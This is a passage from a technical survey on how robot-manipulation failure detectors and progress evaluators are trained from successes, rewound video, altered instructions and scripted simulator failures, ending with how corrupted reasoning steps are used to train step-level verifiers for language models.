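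Recoveries are harder to classify. If the robot drops the cup and then regrasps it, an alarm at the drop correctly identifies a regression but counts as a false alarm because the task succeeds. Including recoveries in the calibration data makes such alarms rarer, but it can cause the detector to miss failures. Suppose the rollout that peaked at 4.4 in the earlier example was a drop and regrasp. With the threshold at 4.4, another drop with the same peak raises no alarm, whether or not the robot picks the cup up again.

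The score may also return to normal even though the robot has not recovered from the failure. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict what a cable-handling robot would see next and used the model's uncertainty as a warning signal. In one rollout, uncertainty rose during harmless aborted grasps and again before the robot dropped a cable. It returned to normal once the cable was out of view, although the robot had not picked the cable up.

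### Why novelty is not failure

For a situation x, the probability that the rollout succeeds is

P(success | x) = P(success) × p(x | success) / p(x)

Here p(x | success) is how common x is among successes, and p(x) is how common it is among all rollouts. We can estimate the first from successful demonstrations but not the second, so a situation that is rare among successes may also be rare among all rollouts.

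Suppose a policy succeeds half the time. It reaches for the cup from the left in 0.1% of successes and 0.01% of failures, and it closes the gripper beside the cup in 1% of successes and 20% of failures. Attempts that reach from the left then succeed 91% of the time, while attempts with the missed grasp succeed only 5% of the time. But a detector that measures rarity among successes scores reaching from the left as more anomalous, because it is ten times rarer there than the missed grasp. Unlabelled rollouts from the policy would supply the missing p(x), the overall frequency of each behaviour, which is one explanation for why they help so much in the theory of learning from successes.

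These errors are more harmful when the score is used as a training reward. If a policy earns more reward for less novelty, it can earn a high reward by never moving, because the opening scene appears in every demonstration. In Ward and colleagues' cable example, uncertainty was lowest when the robot wasn't holding a cable. They suggest that choosing actions to minimise uncertainty might help robots correct failures, but without a separate measure of progress, this could lead the robot to leave the cable alone.

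Such a reward also penalises any method better than the demonstrators' own. As training changes the policy's behaviour, its rollouts stop coming from the distribution used for calibration, so the guarantee no longer holds. Random network distillation was invented to do the opposite, rewarding policies for exploring unfamiliar situations.

### Can uncertainty replace failure data?

A more promising idea is to measure the policy's uncertainty about which action to take. A capable policy may still act correctly in an unfamiliar scene, so uncertainty could separate the unfamiliar scenes it can handle from those where it is likely to fail. The robot could then ask for help when uncertainty is high.

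Römer and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence for this. They train two copies of a policy and measure how much the copies disagree. Each copy generates an action by starting from random noise and adjusting it in small steps. The uncertainty score adds up the squared differences between the two copies' adjustments, giving later steps more weight. The copies should agree in situations the training data covers and disagree elsewhere. As with the other detectors, the threshold is set using successful rollouts.

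This method passed 81% of successes, far more than logpZO or random network distillation did. Its balanced accuracy was 72%, compared with 64% for logpZO. If the 81% and 72% are averages over the same tests, the method caught about 2 × 72 − 81 = 63% of failures. It would then tolerate novelty much better than the other two, but would probably still miss more than a third of failures.

Disagreement between the copies also can't reveal errors they share. Both may confidently reach for the bowl, or choose a sensible grasp that slips because the cup is wet. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that some situations look simple but involve difficult physical contact.

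Even a much better uncertainty score would face the calibration problem that Tian and colleagues raise, because successes alone can't show how many failures score below its threshold. Römer and colleagues likewise note that they would need failure data to limit how many failures FIPER misses.

Measuring the miss rate may take far fewer failures than training a classifier. If a detector catches all 59 failures in a random sample, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of failures, because a detector that missed 5% would catch all 59 only 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). Farid and colleagues used labelled failures to bound the rates of both missed failures and false alarms, and found that the bounds depend mainly on the number of examples of the rarer outcome. For a drone avoiding obstacles, they guaranteed an overall error rate of at most 12.8% and measured 10.1% in simulation.

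Those failures have to resemble the ones that occur in use. *SAFE* (2025) trains a detector on both successes and failures, using the policy's internal activity. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested this detector on a real robot with new objects, clutter and different lighting. With one of two policies, the detector's F1 score was 0.41, while flagging every rollout would have scored 0.73. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Adding rollouts with altered scenes and instructions to the detector's training and calibration data raised its score to 0.54.

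## Failures made by playing successful video backwards

Collecting real failures takes a lot of work, but successful recordings can be turned into artificial ones. If a video shows a robot grasping and lifting a cup, the same video played backwards shows it lowering the cup, letting go and moving away. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used clips like this to train an evaluator whose score can fall as well as rise.

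### How ReWiND works

ReWiND starts with about five demonstrations of each of 15 to 20 tasks, recorded in the setting where the policy will later learn. It adds roughly 356,000 trajectories from Open X-Embodiment. The evaluator R receives an instruction z and the frames o₁ to oₜ seen so far, and returns a score for the latest frame. For an ordinary clip of T frames, the loss is

Σₜ (R(o₁…oₜ, z) − t/T)² + Σₜ R(o′₁…o′ₜ, z)²

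The first sum is the usual fit to elapsed time. In the second, o′ is a video of an unrelated task, and its target is zero throughout.

To rewind a clip, the method picks a random split point i and a random number of frames k. It plays the clip forwards from o₁ to oᵢ, then backwards from oᵢ₋₁ to oᵢ₋ₖ, and discards the remaining frames. The targets for the forward part are still t/T. The target for the t-th rewound frame is (i − t)/T, so the loss for the rewound part is

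Σₜ (R(o₁…oᵢ, oᵢ₋₁…oᵢ₋ₜ, z) − (i − t)/T)², for t from 1 to k

With T = 10, i = 6 and k = 3, the evaluator receives frames 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 5, 4 and 3. The targets rise from 0.1 to 0.6, then fall through 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The method rewinds 80% of its training clips. In a tenth of the rewound clips, it rewinds only the last three frames, to help the evaluator score attempts that nearly succeed.

Each rewound frame keeps the label it had in the original recording. Frame 3, for example, is labeled 0.3 both when the clip plays forward and when it plays backward. An evaluator that sees one frame at a time therefore gets no new information from rewinding. Rewinding helps evaluators with memory, which can otherwise fit time labels by counting frames. Counting gives 0.9 for the ninth frame of the rewound clip, but the label is 0.3. To fit both kinds of clip, the evaluator has to use what the frame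 shows.

The evaluator still needs some information about order, because a video of a drawer being pulled open can contain the same frames as a video of it being pushed shut. But a position marker on every frame would directly show the evaluator how much time has passed. ReWiND avoids this by marking only the first frame, which shows the evaluator how the scene looked at the start.

### Ranking failed and successful rollouts

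Zhang and colleagues tested the evaluator on 17 unfamiliar tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. For each task, they trained a policy from scratch and saved two failures, two near-successes and two successes from different points in its training. They then ranked the three groups by the evaluator's scores and calculated Spearman's correlation with the correct order. They also measured the average score gap between neighbouring groups.

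| Version of ReWiND | Correlation with time, unseen demonstrations | Rollout ranking | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Without rewinding | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Position markers on every frame | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.33 |

Rewinding helped most with ranking rollouts, which was its purpose. The correlation on the training demonstrations was 1.00 with or without rewinding, so checking only those would have shown no difference. Marking every frame improved the fit to unseen demonstrations but made the ranking of rollouts worse. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the evaluator learned to predict rising scores regardless of the video.

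These correlations come from few rankings. With three groups, swapping two neighbours lowers a task's correlation from 1 to 0.5. Over 17 tasks, six such swaps would produce an average of 0.82, 10 would produce 0.71, and 15 would produce 0.56. The benefit of rewinding is probably real, but the difference between marking one frame and marking all of them could easily be due to chance.

Rewinding also can't make up for a lack of relevant successes. Without demonstrations from the target setting, the ranking correlation was only 0.18. When Liang and colleagues trained a larger version of ReWiND's network on *ROBOMETER*'s data, its ranking of rollouts in unfamiliar scenes was close to chance.

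### Training policies

On eight unfamiliar Meta-World tasks, policies trained with ReWiND's scores reached a success rate of 79% after 100,000 steps, averaged over the middle half of the results. Policies trained with the best competing evaluator, which learns to score later frames higher, reached about 40%. Policies rewarded only for finishing the task stayed near zero.

Zhang and colleagues also trained policies on a pair of inexpensive real robot arms. About an hour of practice per task raised the average success rate on five tasks from 12% to 68%. With the competing evaluator, it rose only from 8% to 10%. None of these experiments tested ReWiND without rewinding, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the reversed clips.

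A person also supplied part of the reward on the real robot. They watched each attempt, signalled when it succeeded and reset the scene. The signal ended the attempt and added a bonus of 125, whereas the evaluator's score was designed to add at most 1 per step, for up to 250 steps. Training also used the outcomes to draw equally on successful and failed attempts.

A false acceptance by the evaluator therefore couldn't end an attempt or earn the bonus. Zhang and colleagues considered detecting success with a threshold on the score, but the range of scores varied too much between unfamiliar tasks. The rise to 68% is good evidence that the score can guide a policy towards a goal, but it doesn't show that the evaluator can detect when the policy has reached it.

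Even with the human signal, ReWiND did not help policies that confidently performed the wrong task. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to a penalty that kept each policy close to its original behaviour, and partly to the time it takes to unlearn bad habits.

### Rewinding with better labels

Chen and colleagues tested rewinding separately in their stage-based evaluator. Each training input contained an opening frame and eight frames sampled one second apart, and they added as many as four earlier frames in reverse order. Besides the shirt-folding test, they ran a test in which a robot unloaded dishes from a rack, again with 12 successes, 12 partial successes and 12 failures.

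| Evaluator | Shirt failures classified correctly | Dish failures classified correctly | Successes classified correctly, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND, with elapsed-time labels | 7 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 24 of 24 |
| Stage labels, no rewinding | 9 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 24 of 24 |
| Stage labels with rewinding | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 22 of 24 |

Rewinding helped on both tasks, which makes the original result more convincing. But ReWiND did slightly worse on failures than the stage-based evaluator did without rewinding, so reversed clips don't replace good labels. The two misclassified successes, both from the dish task, may be a side effect of making the evaluator more conservative.

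This experiment is better evidence about ranking than about false acceptance. Chen and colleagues separated partial successes from failures by splitting the unsuccessful rollouts at their median average score. Without rewinding, the evaluator misclassified three partial successes and three failures in the shirt test, as it would if it ranked three failures above three partial successes. It may not have accepted any failure as a complete success.

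### Preferences, shuffling and pairs

*ROBOMETER* uses rewound video to create both falling progress targets and pairs of clips to compare. From one successful recording, Liang and colleagues choose three points in time, such as frames 2, 5 and 8. The preferred clip runs from frame 2 to frame 8. The rejected clip either runs to frame 8 and then back to frame 5, or runs backwards from frame 8 to frame 2. The model learns to predict which clip shows the instruction being carried out better. Both clips contain the same number of frames after sampling, so the model can't use length to identify the preferred one.

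Adding comparisons to progress training raised Kendall's tau from 0.31 to 0.54 in unfamiliar scenes, even though the training data contained no recorded failures. But the comparisons also included videos of the wrong task, so some of the improvement may have come from those.

Ma and colleagues shuffle frames to prevent scores that simply rise with time. Shuffling creates no failures and leaves the correct score for each frame unchanged.

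The survey by Liang and colleagues lets readers compare shuffling with other ways of showing frames to the same model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their test covers moments when the true task state rose or fell, and only about 10% of these were falls.

| How the model sees the video | Falls it detected | Predicted falls that were real |
|---|---|---|
| Frames in shuffled order | 42% | 17% |
| Frames in their true order | 20% | 69% |
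| Two frames at a time | 38% | 29% |

Shuffling roughly doubled the share of falls that the model detected, but five out of six of its predicted falls were wrong. The prompts also differed in other ways, so frame order may not explain the whole difference. Still, shuffling is not a reliable way to detect lost progress. The older model that Ma and colleagues used may have needed it more.

Like TimeRewarder, other methods train on pairs of frames in either order. Robo-Dopamine predicts a signed "hop" between an earlier and a later state. It scales a forward hop by the progress that remains and a backward hop by the progress already made. Moving from 0.4 to 0.7 progress is a hop of 0.3/0.6 = +0.50, and moving back is a hop of −0.3/0.7 = −0.43. This scaling keeps the running total between 0 and 1.

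Training on backward hops doesn't guarantee that the evaluator will detect real ones. In the survey's test, the smallest Robo-Dopamine model detected 40% of falls, but only 13.5% of the falls it predicted were real, compared with about 10% for random predictions.

The survey also describes World Value Models, which divides a recording into chunks and keeps, repeats or reverses the frames in each. Repeating frames imitates a stalled robot, which reversal alone can't do.

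### Which failures reversal can imitate

Reversing a successful recording changes the order of its frames but adds no new scenes. It can imitate failures whose scenes all appear in the recording, such as a robot taking the cup back out of the box, or reaching towards the cup and withdrawing without grasping it.

Many failures involve scenes that no successful video contains. Playing a pouring video backwards shows the nuts returning to the cup, but never shows them landing outside the plate. Reversal also doesn't produce a broken cup, a bowl in the box where the cup should be, a gripper hitting the side of the box, or the cup landing just outside the box. Rewinding the last three frames shows the robot reaching the goal and then undoing it, which differs from narrowly missing the goal. Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, likewise argue that reversal teaches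 an evaluator about undoing but leaves out many plausible robot failures, though they did not test rewinding itself.

Even for a dropped cup, reversed video only partly matches the real failure. In the reversed video, the gripper lowers the cup to the table and then opens. In a real drop, the cup falls while the gripper stays in the air. Liang and colleagues make the same criticism in their survey, noting that a real drop unfolds forward in time. The progress targets also differ. In a ten-frame clip, a rewound target falls by 0.1 per frame, whereas true progress can fall from 0.6 to 0 at once.

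The difference matters less when frames are far apart. An evaluator that sees one frame per second may see only the cup in the air and then on the table, whether the robot dropped or lowered it. The gripper's position would still differ, but the evaluator wouldn't need to have seen the fall.

The survey's data on real robots give some idea of how common each case is. Of 1,702 recorded decreases in progress, 50.7% came at the end of a failed attempt and 41.4% followed a drop or a failed release. Another 3.9% followed the loss of a condition the robot had already achieved, and 3.2% a placement at the wrong destination. The remaining 0.9% followed actions that had no effect.

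By a generous count, reversal can roughly imitate the first three groups, which make up 96% of the falls in progress. This is a share of those falls, not of all failures, so it leaves out many near misses and failures in which the robot never makes progress.

Some evidence suggests that reversed video helps most with detecting when a robot undoes its progress. *ROBOMETER*'s evaluator detected 55% of the falls in which the robot lost something it had already achieved, and the larger Robo-Dopamine 2.0 model detected 68%. These rates were 40 and 35 percentage points higher than the rates at which each evaluator predicted falls overall. Those were the largest differences among the specialised evaluators that saw a single camera view.

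This evidence is limited because these 66 falls came from only seven rollouts and *ROBOMETER* also trained on real failures. It did much worse on falls in general, predicting a rise in 74% of the cases where progress fell.

### Does reversal teach recovery?

The rewound clips in ReWiND and the clips in *ROBOMETER* that run forwards and then backwards all end while progress is still falling. Chen and colleagues also put their reversed frames at the end. None of these clips shows a robot losing progress and then regaining it.

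Two evaluators could therefore fit the clips equally well. One tracks the state of the cup, so its score rises again when the robot picks the cup up. The other learns that once progress starts to fall, it keeps falling. Rewound clips and ordinary successful ones would not reveal the second evaluator's mistake unless some of the successes included a recovery.

The clip could supply the missing case by playing forwards again from frame 4 to frame 10 after rewinding from frame 6 to frame 3. The targets would rise to 0.6, fall to 0.3 and rise again to 1.0. This would need no new recordings or labels. The imitation would still be imperfect because the second grasp would repeat the first exactly, whereas after a real drop the cup may have rolled away or landed on its side.

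Real retries avoid this problem. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) uses retries in robot demonstrations to train an evaluator on the loss of progress and the correction that follows. According to the paper, retries are common in these demonstrations and often need little extra labelling, but developers usually ignore or discard them.

### Physically impossible clips

Reversal works well for opening a drawer but badly for many other actions. When video of pouring is reversed, liquid rises into a cup, and when video of a drop is reversed, the cup rises from the table into the gripper. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some clips are implausible, but argue that the policy will never produce such sequences, so the evaluator's scores for them should not affect reinforcement learning.

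The reply is right about the scores for those exact clips, but training on them also changes the network that scores ordinary video. An evaluator might learn to give lower scores to clips that show signs of reversed playback, such as liquid rising. It would then fit the rewound clips without learning to recognise real failures, which lack those signs. ReWiND reduces this risk by using only 16 frames per clip and encoding each image separately, which removes much of the fine detail of motion.

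Rewinding causes a more serious problem when a successful recording already contains a mistake. In the earlier ten-frame recording, the robot lifts the cup at frame 4 and drops it at frame 5. If ReWiND plays this recording to frame 6 and then rewinds to frame 3, the cup jumps from the table back into the gripper between frames 5 and 4. True progress rises from 0 to 0.6, but the target falls from 0.5 to 0.4. In the forward part of the clip, the time-based target already rises as the cup drops, so rewinding adds a second error to the training data.

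The ablations suggest that implausible clips don't cancel out the benefit of rewinding, at least on the tasks tested. But the ablations don't show whether these clips are harmless, because both experiments removed all the rewound clips at once. A direct test would compare an evaluator trained on every rewound clip with one trained only on the plausible ones.

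## Failures made by changing the instruction or scripting a mistake

A recording of a robot successfully putting a bowl in a box becomes an example of failure when it is paired with the instruction to put a cup in the box. This method uses real video and doesn't require anyone to run a robot again. Other mistakes, such as a gripper that never closes, require new motion, which researchers usually script in a simulator.

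### Changing the instruction

The simplest method starts with two recordings of different tasks. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang and colleagues pick one of the two instructions at random and train the model to prefer the video that matches it. The other video gets a progress target of 0 on every frame, however well the robot performed. ReWiND also gives unrelated videos a target of 0.

Pairing videos with random instructions can produce failures that are too easy to detect. If the instruction mentions a cup and the video shows only a drawer, the evaluator can reject the pair because there is no cup. *I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) therefore takes the wrong instruction from the same group of tasks as the video. A video of a robot lifting the red block might be paired with "lift the blue block", and one of a block turning right with "rotate the block left". In the second case, the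 right object is moving, so the evaluator has to check which way it turns.

Zero can also be the wrong label for a video paired with a random instruction. A video of the robot putting the cup in the box shows it completing "pick up the cup" and most of "put the cup in the box and close the lid", but random pairing would give the video a zero for both instructions.

### Instructions with graded scores

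In *RoboReward*, Lee and colleagues generate instructions that a successful video satisfies only partly, and score each from 1 to 5. GPT-5 mini first describes the video from frames one second apart, then plans four ways the video could fall short. A smaller language model writes one command for each score. GPT-5 mini then checks the commands against the video, and the method generates new ones if the set is inconsistent.

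For the clean cup recording, the result might look like this:

| Score | Meaning | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Every requirement met | Put the cup in the box |
| 4 | One minor requirement missed | Put the cup in the box with its handle facing left |
| 3 | A major requirement missed | Put the cup beside the box |
| 2 | A small, insufficient change | Put the cup on the top shelf |
| 1 | Nothing relevant done | Wipe the table |

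The scores depend only on the final state, so a robot that drops the cup and regrasps it still earns a 5.

Lee and colleagues also cut successful videos short and kept the original instruction, much as Gumbsch and colleagues did. Together with RoboArena rollouts scored by people, they had 45,072 training examples. They fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, on these examples and tested the fine-tuned models on 2,831 videos with human-checked labels. They measured error as the average distance between the predicted and correct scores.

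| Evaluator | Error, all sources | Error, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| Same model before training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Same model before training | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Trained without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Trained without shortened videos or changed instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

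The first column gives each source dataset equal weight, so RoboArena barely affects it. It may also overstate GPT-5 mini's performance, because that model helped create the labels and the human checkers saw its reasoning.

The model in the last row trained on Open X-Embodiment successes, all labelled 5, and on RoboArena's mixture of successes and failures. Its overall error was higher than before this training. It had seen failures from only one type of robot, so it may have learned to give a 5 to nearly every attempt by other types. This is good evidence that adding successes without failures can make a pretrained evaluator worse.

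The benefit of the artificial failures is harder to judge. Outside RoboArena, the same method generated the training and test failures, which favours models trained on the training failures. On RoboArena, where real policies produced the failures, removing the artificial ones from the training data made almost no difference.

The larger model's scores also worked as a reward for training a real robot. In 20 trials per task, training with them raised success from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. Training with rewards from a person reached 75% and 90%. Lee and colleagues didn't repeat the training with an evaluator trained without the artificial failures, so the gain may have come from other parts of the evaluator's data.

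### What a changed instruction can't teach

Changed instructions teach an evaluator to recognize which task the robot did, but little about how a task goes wrong, because every video shows a robot doing something competently. An evaluator could label every example correctly by checking only that the robot handled the named object and moved it to roughly the named place. It would reject the bowl but might accept a cup that landed just outside the box. Shortened videos don't show that near miss either.

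One result seems to contradict this. Grislain and colleagues trained a model on changed instructions in one simulator and tested it on 400 scripted failures in another. About 85% of these were physical mistakes such as missed grasps, which the training data didn't contain. The model flagged 89% of the failures. They suggest that it learned to check whether the robot's motion matches the instruction, which would help with both kinds of failure.

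However, the test contained no successes, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. On real DROID recordings, without further training, the model rejected about 92% of the mismatched instructions but also 68% of the successes, so it may tend to reject unfamiliar videos. Training its final layers on DROID reduced the false alarms to 30% of successes, but the model then accepted 21% of the mismatches.

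### Breaking a simulated success

To show a physical mistake, someone has to change what the robot does. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues start from one successful real demonstration. They rebuild the scene in two simulators, one realistic and one plain, and check that the recorded motion succeeds in both.

The method then moves the object and adjusts the robot's path to match. If T_cup and T_gripper are the original positions and orientations of the cup and gripper, and T′_cup is the cup's new one, the new gripper pose is

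T′_gripper = T′_cup · T_cup⁻¹ · T_gripper

The last two terms give the gripper's pose relative to the cup, and the first applies it at the cup's new location. Suppose the cup stands at (40, 10) on the table, in centimetres, and the gripper is 3 cm to its right, at (43, 10). If the cup moves to (50, 20) and turns 90° anticlockwise, the 3 cm offset turns with it, and the gripper goes to (50, 23).

Next, the method chooses a stage of the task and applies one of seven failure operators. These make the robot:

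- stop before the stage begins
- leave its gripper open
- bump into something
- move too little
- halt while carrying the object
- release it early
- aim beside the goal

The motion before the chosen stage stays the same. The method recalculates the joint movements for the edited part and replays the whole attempt in both simulators.

The label comes from about five ordered milestones: contact, secure grasp, lifting, alignment with the goal and completion. A milestone counts only if the robot has reached all the earlier ones. If it has reached k of them, the label is 0.2k.

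Suppose the method applies early release while the robot is carrying the cup. The gripper reaches the cup, grasps it and lifts it, but opens when it is halfway to the box, and the cup falls to the table. The robot has reached three milestones, so the label is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The method keeps the attempt only if it fails in both simulators, gets the same label in both and ends in a stable state. If the cup slips before the lift in one simulator, the labels are 0.4 and 0.6, and the method discards the attempt. It selects 29 of the passing attempts per task, covering a range of mistakes and labels. People only have to record the demonstration, build the scene and define the milestones.

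The label records the furthest progress an attempt made, even if the robot later lost it. That is a reasonable way to rank whole attempts, but Thiruvenkadam and colleagues use the label as the progress target for the last frame of a failed attempt. In the example, that frame shows the cup back on the table, so true progress is 0, but the target is 0.6. Scripted failures still improved training on real robots, as did every other source of failures the researchers compared.

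A simulator can supply better targets because it records when the cup fell. *DenseReward* (2026) scripts collisions, falls and jerky movements, and gives each moment its own reward. In one type of attempt, the robot hits an obstacle, plans a new path and finishes the task, so the reward drops and climbs again. Rewound clips usually lack this loss and recovery of progress.

### AHA and FailSafe

*AHA* (Duan, Pumacay and colleagues, 2024) introduced FailGen, the best-known generator of scripted failures, which is built on a simulator called RLBench. RLBench describes each task as a series of key poses, and FailGen changes them. It can skip the command to close the gripper, loosen the grip during transport, shift or rotate a pose, or leave out a rotation. It can also put actions in the wrong order or send the robot to the wrong object. The simulator's success check confirms that the task has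 failed.

FailGen produced about 49,000 training examples from 79 tasks. Each pairs images of an attempt with a question about whether a step succeeded and, if not, why. The resulting model, AHA, correctly classified every example in a test set that FailGen had made in a second simulator. On RoboFail, a set of real failures by a robot arm, it was right 64.3% of the time. GPT-4o, given five examples in its prompt, scored 97.1% and 57.1% on the same two tests. Because GPT-4o came so close in the simulator, AHA's perfect score there is weak evidence that the training helped, and its advantage on real failures was only 7 percentage points.

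*FailSafe* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, 2025) pairs failures with corrections. It shifts or rotates one planned pose, or freezes the arm for a while, and keeps the attempt if the task fails. To find a correction, it matches a pose from the failed path with one from the correct path and calculates the movement between them. It then replays the task with that movement included and keeps the correction only if the robot succeeds.

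FailSafe, the model trained on this data, was 90.9% accurate on new layouts of the same three simulated tasks. One comparison model always answered "no failure" and scored 24%, so about 76% of the test examples were failures. A model that always answered "failure" would have scored about 76%, better than GPT-4o's 70%. FailSafe's corrections also raised the average success rate of one weak policy, OpenVLA, from 14.7% to 37.3%. But Lin and colleagues ran all of these tests in simulation, so the results don't show whether the model works on a real robot.

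### Detecting failures on real robots

The most useful real-world test combines both ways of making failures. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) scripts mistakes in RLBench and changes the instructions for real recordings from the BridgeDataV2 dataset. It also makes some failures by replacing a recording's final image with its first, as if the robot had done nothing. Pacaud and colleagues considered editing the real images to show mistakes, but judged current image editors too physically unreliable.

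Their model checks written plans before the robot moves, then compares images from before and after each step. The table gives its accuracy on three real-world tests it wasn't trained on. For tests that include plans, the figure is the average of its accuracy at checking plans and at comparing images.

| Training failures | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 73% | 75% |
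| Simulated only | 69% | 72% | 66% |
| Real recordings only | 71% | 68% | 77% |
| Both | 78% | 83% | 85% |

Training on only the simulated or only the real examples helped on some tests and hurt on others, while training on both helped on all three. Part of the gain could come from having more data, since the combined set had about 31,000 examples, compared with 18,000 simulated and 13,000 real ones. Pacaud and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily as they added data.

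Of the three test sets, UR5-Fail is the closest to ordinary use for judging completed steps, because a robot policy produced its failures. Guardian and GPT-4o with no extra training both scored 77% on it, while Guardian led by 6 percentage points on each of the other two. GPT-4o scored 80% on RoboFail in this study but 55.4% in Duan and colleagues' first test without examples, so how researchers present the task can matter more than the differences between models.

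Across simulated and real tests, Guardian accepted 91% of successful steps and caught 76% of failed ones. It caught 96% of failures in which nothing had changed and 89% of imprecise grasps and pushes, but only 61% of failures in which the right object ended up in the wrong place or state. These failures look the most like successes, and scripting examples of them wasn't enough for Guardian to catch them reliably.

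Guardian was still useful on a real robot, which could replan or retry a step when the model flagged a failure. In 60 ordinary trials, the robot succeeded 44 times with Guardian and 34 times without a verifier. In another 60 trials, where people moved or swapped objects during the task, it succeeded 38 times with Guardian and 9 times without a verifier. When the verifier was the same underlying model without failure training, the robot succeeded in 28 of the ordinary trials, fewer than with no verifier, and in 25 of the trials where objects were moved or swapped.

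### What the scripts leave out

Researchers who script a failure know its cause and exact time without annotation. Scripting also transfers easily to new settings. *LabRobFail* (2026), for example, applies it to simulated robots in chemistry laboratories.

A script produces only the mistakes on its list. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that AHA's explanations stay close to the failures it trained on, and suggest collecting more varied ones from trained policies. FailSafe doesn't cover errors such as choosing the wrong object. Pacaud and colleagues checked their own list by running a policy on 92 simulated tasks and labelling three failures from each. The mistakes fell into similar categories in similar proportions. This is encouraging, but the check covered only one policy in one simulator.

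A script also doesn't react to its own mistake. After FailSafe shifts a pose, the arm continues through the remaining planned poses. A learned policy responds to the changed scene and may freeze, grasp at empty air or push the cup further away. An evaluator has to score these later behaviors too, but a list of initial mistakes doesn't include them. Lin and colleagues' frozen-arm failures cover one of them, and OpenVLA did freeze this way in their tests.

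Simulated physics is another problem. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues had to define the collision shapes of cups, a box, a roll of tape and a pot lid so that gripping and pouring would work properly. Requiring two simulators to agree removes some errors, but not those they share. It probably also removes close calls, such as a cup that balances on the edge of the box in one simulator and falls in the other. These are the cases an evaluator most needs in its training data.

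Some researchers now replace the simulator with a world model, which generates video of what would happen if the robot took given actions. *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026) alters the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by closing the gripper late or too weakly, and generates realistic video of the result. It rejects clips in which the robot's motion doesn't match its actions, using a threshold set on successful recordings.

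*FailureGen* (2026) instead takes the robot's movements from real failures and generates video of them in new scenes. In a preliminary test, a detector trained on real and generated failures found 33 of 36 failures, compared with 28 for one trained on the real failures alone. Average precision, which also penalises false alarms, rose from 0.41 to 0.51. This approach can show a known mistake in many more settings, but only after a robot has made it.

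## Corrupted reasoning steps for training verifiers

Corrupting a written solution doesn't require a robot or simulator, and whoever changes a line knows exactly where the error is. It is harder to produce errors that prepare a verifier for the mistakes language models make.

### What a step verifier learns from

A step verifier receives a question and a solution divided into steps. For step t, it reads the question and steps 1 to t, then returns a score rₜ between 0 and 1 for whether step t is correct. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss

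−Σₜ [yₜ log rₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − rₜ)]

where yₜ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. To compare whole solutions, developers combine the step scores, for example by taking the lowest score, the product of all the scores or the score of the last step.

If every training solution is correct, every yₜ is 1, so a verifier that accepts every step has zero loss. As with other evaluators, training only on successes can't distinguish this verifier from one that detects errors.

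Even datasets with labelled errors contain mostly correct steps. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) examined PRM800K, a large set of human-labelled solutions. Only 14.2% of the solutions were correct throughout, but 73.1% of the steps were correct, because a solution can have many correct steps before its first mistake. They attribute verifiers' leniency to this imbalance. On the PRMBench benchmark, Qwen-PRM-7B recognised 95% of correct steps but only 31% of wrong ones. GenPRM-7B, in the same comparison, had the opposite problem, recognising 74% of wrong steps but only 52% of correct ones.

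PRMBench tests verifiers on deliberately inserted errors rather than ordinary mistakes. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a language model created these errors by altering solutions, and people then checked them. A verifier may miss some of them because they differ from the errors in its training data.

### Recomputing the steps after an error

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, corrupt problems in formal logic, where a program can check every inference. Their method has five stages:

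1. Build a correct chain. The program starts from the target conclusion and works backwards through rule templates to the given facts, while a symbolic prover confirms that each step follows.
2. Choose a step and corrupt it in a way that fits its rule. If exactly one of A and B is true and A is false, then B must be true. A typical corruption treats the rule as if A and B had to match, and concludes that B is false.
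3. Add the wrong conclusion to the known facts and have the prover recompute every later step from there.
4. Check that the wrong conclusion doesn't follow from the steps before it. If it does, discard the chain.
5. Translate the correct and corrupted chains into prose, using the same names and background for both.

The earlier arithmetic problem shows why the third stage matters. Suppose each shop also packs its cups in sets of five, which adds a fourth line.

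| Line | Correct solution | Error in line 2, later lines recomputed | Error in line 2, later lines unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cups delivered | 12 × 15 = 180 | 12 × 15 = 180 | 12 × 15 = 180 |
| 2. Cups left | 180 − 30 = 150 | 180 − 30 = 140 | 180 − 30 = 140 |
| 3. Each shop's share | 150 ÷ 2 = 75 | 140 ÷ 2 = 70 | 150 ÷ 2 = 75 |
| 4. Packs per shop | 75 ÷ 5 = 15 | 70 ÷ 5 = 14 | 75 ÷ 5 = 15 |

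The corrupted line 2 passes the check in stage four because 180 cups minus 30 broken ones leaves 150, not 140. The check would discard a chain whose altered second line was (12 − 2) × 15 = 150, because 30 cups fill two boxes, which makes that line a valid alternative.

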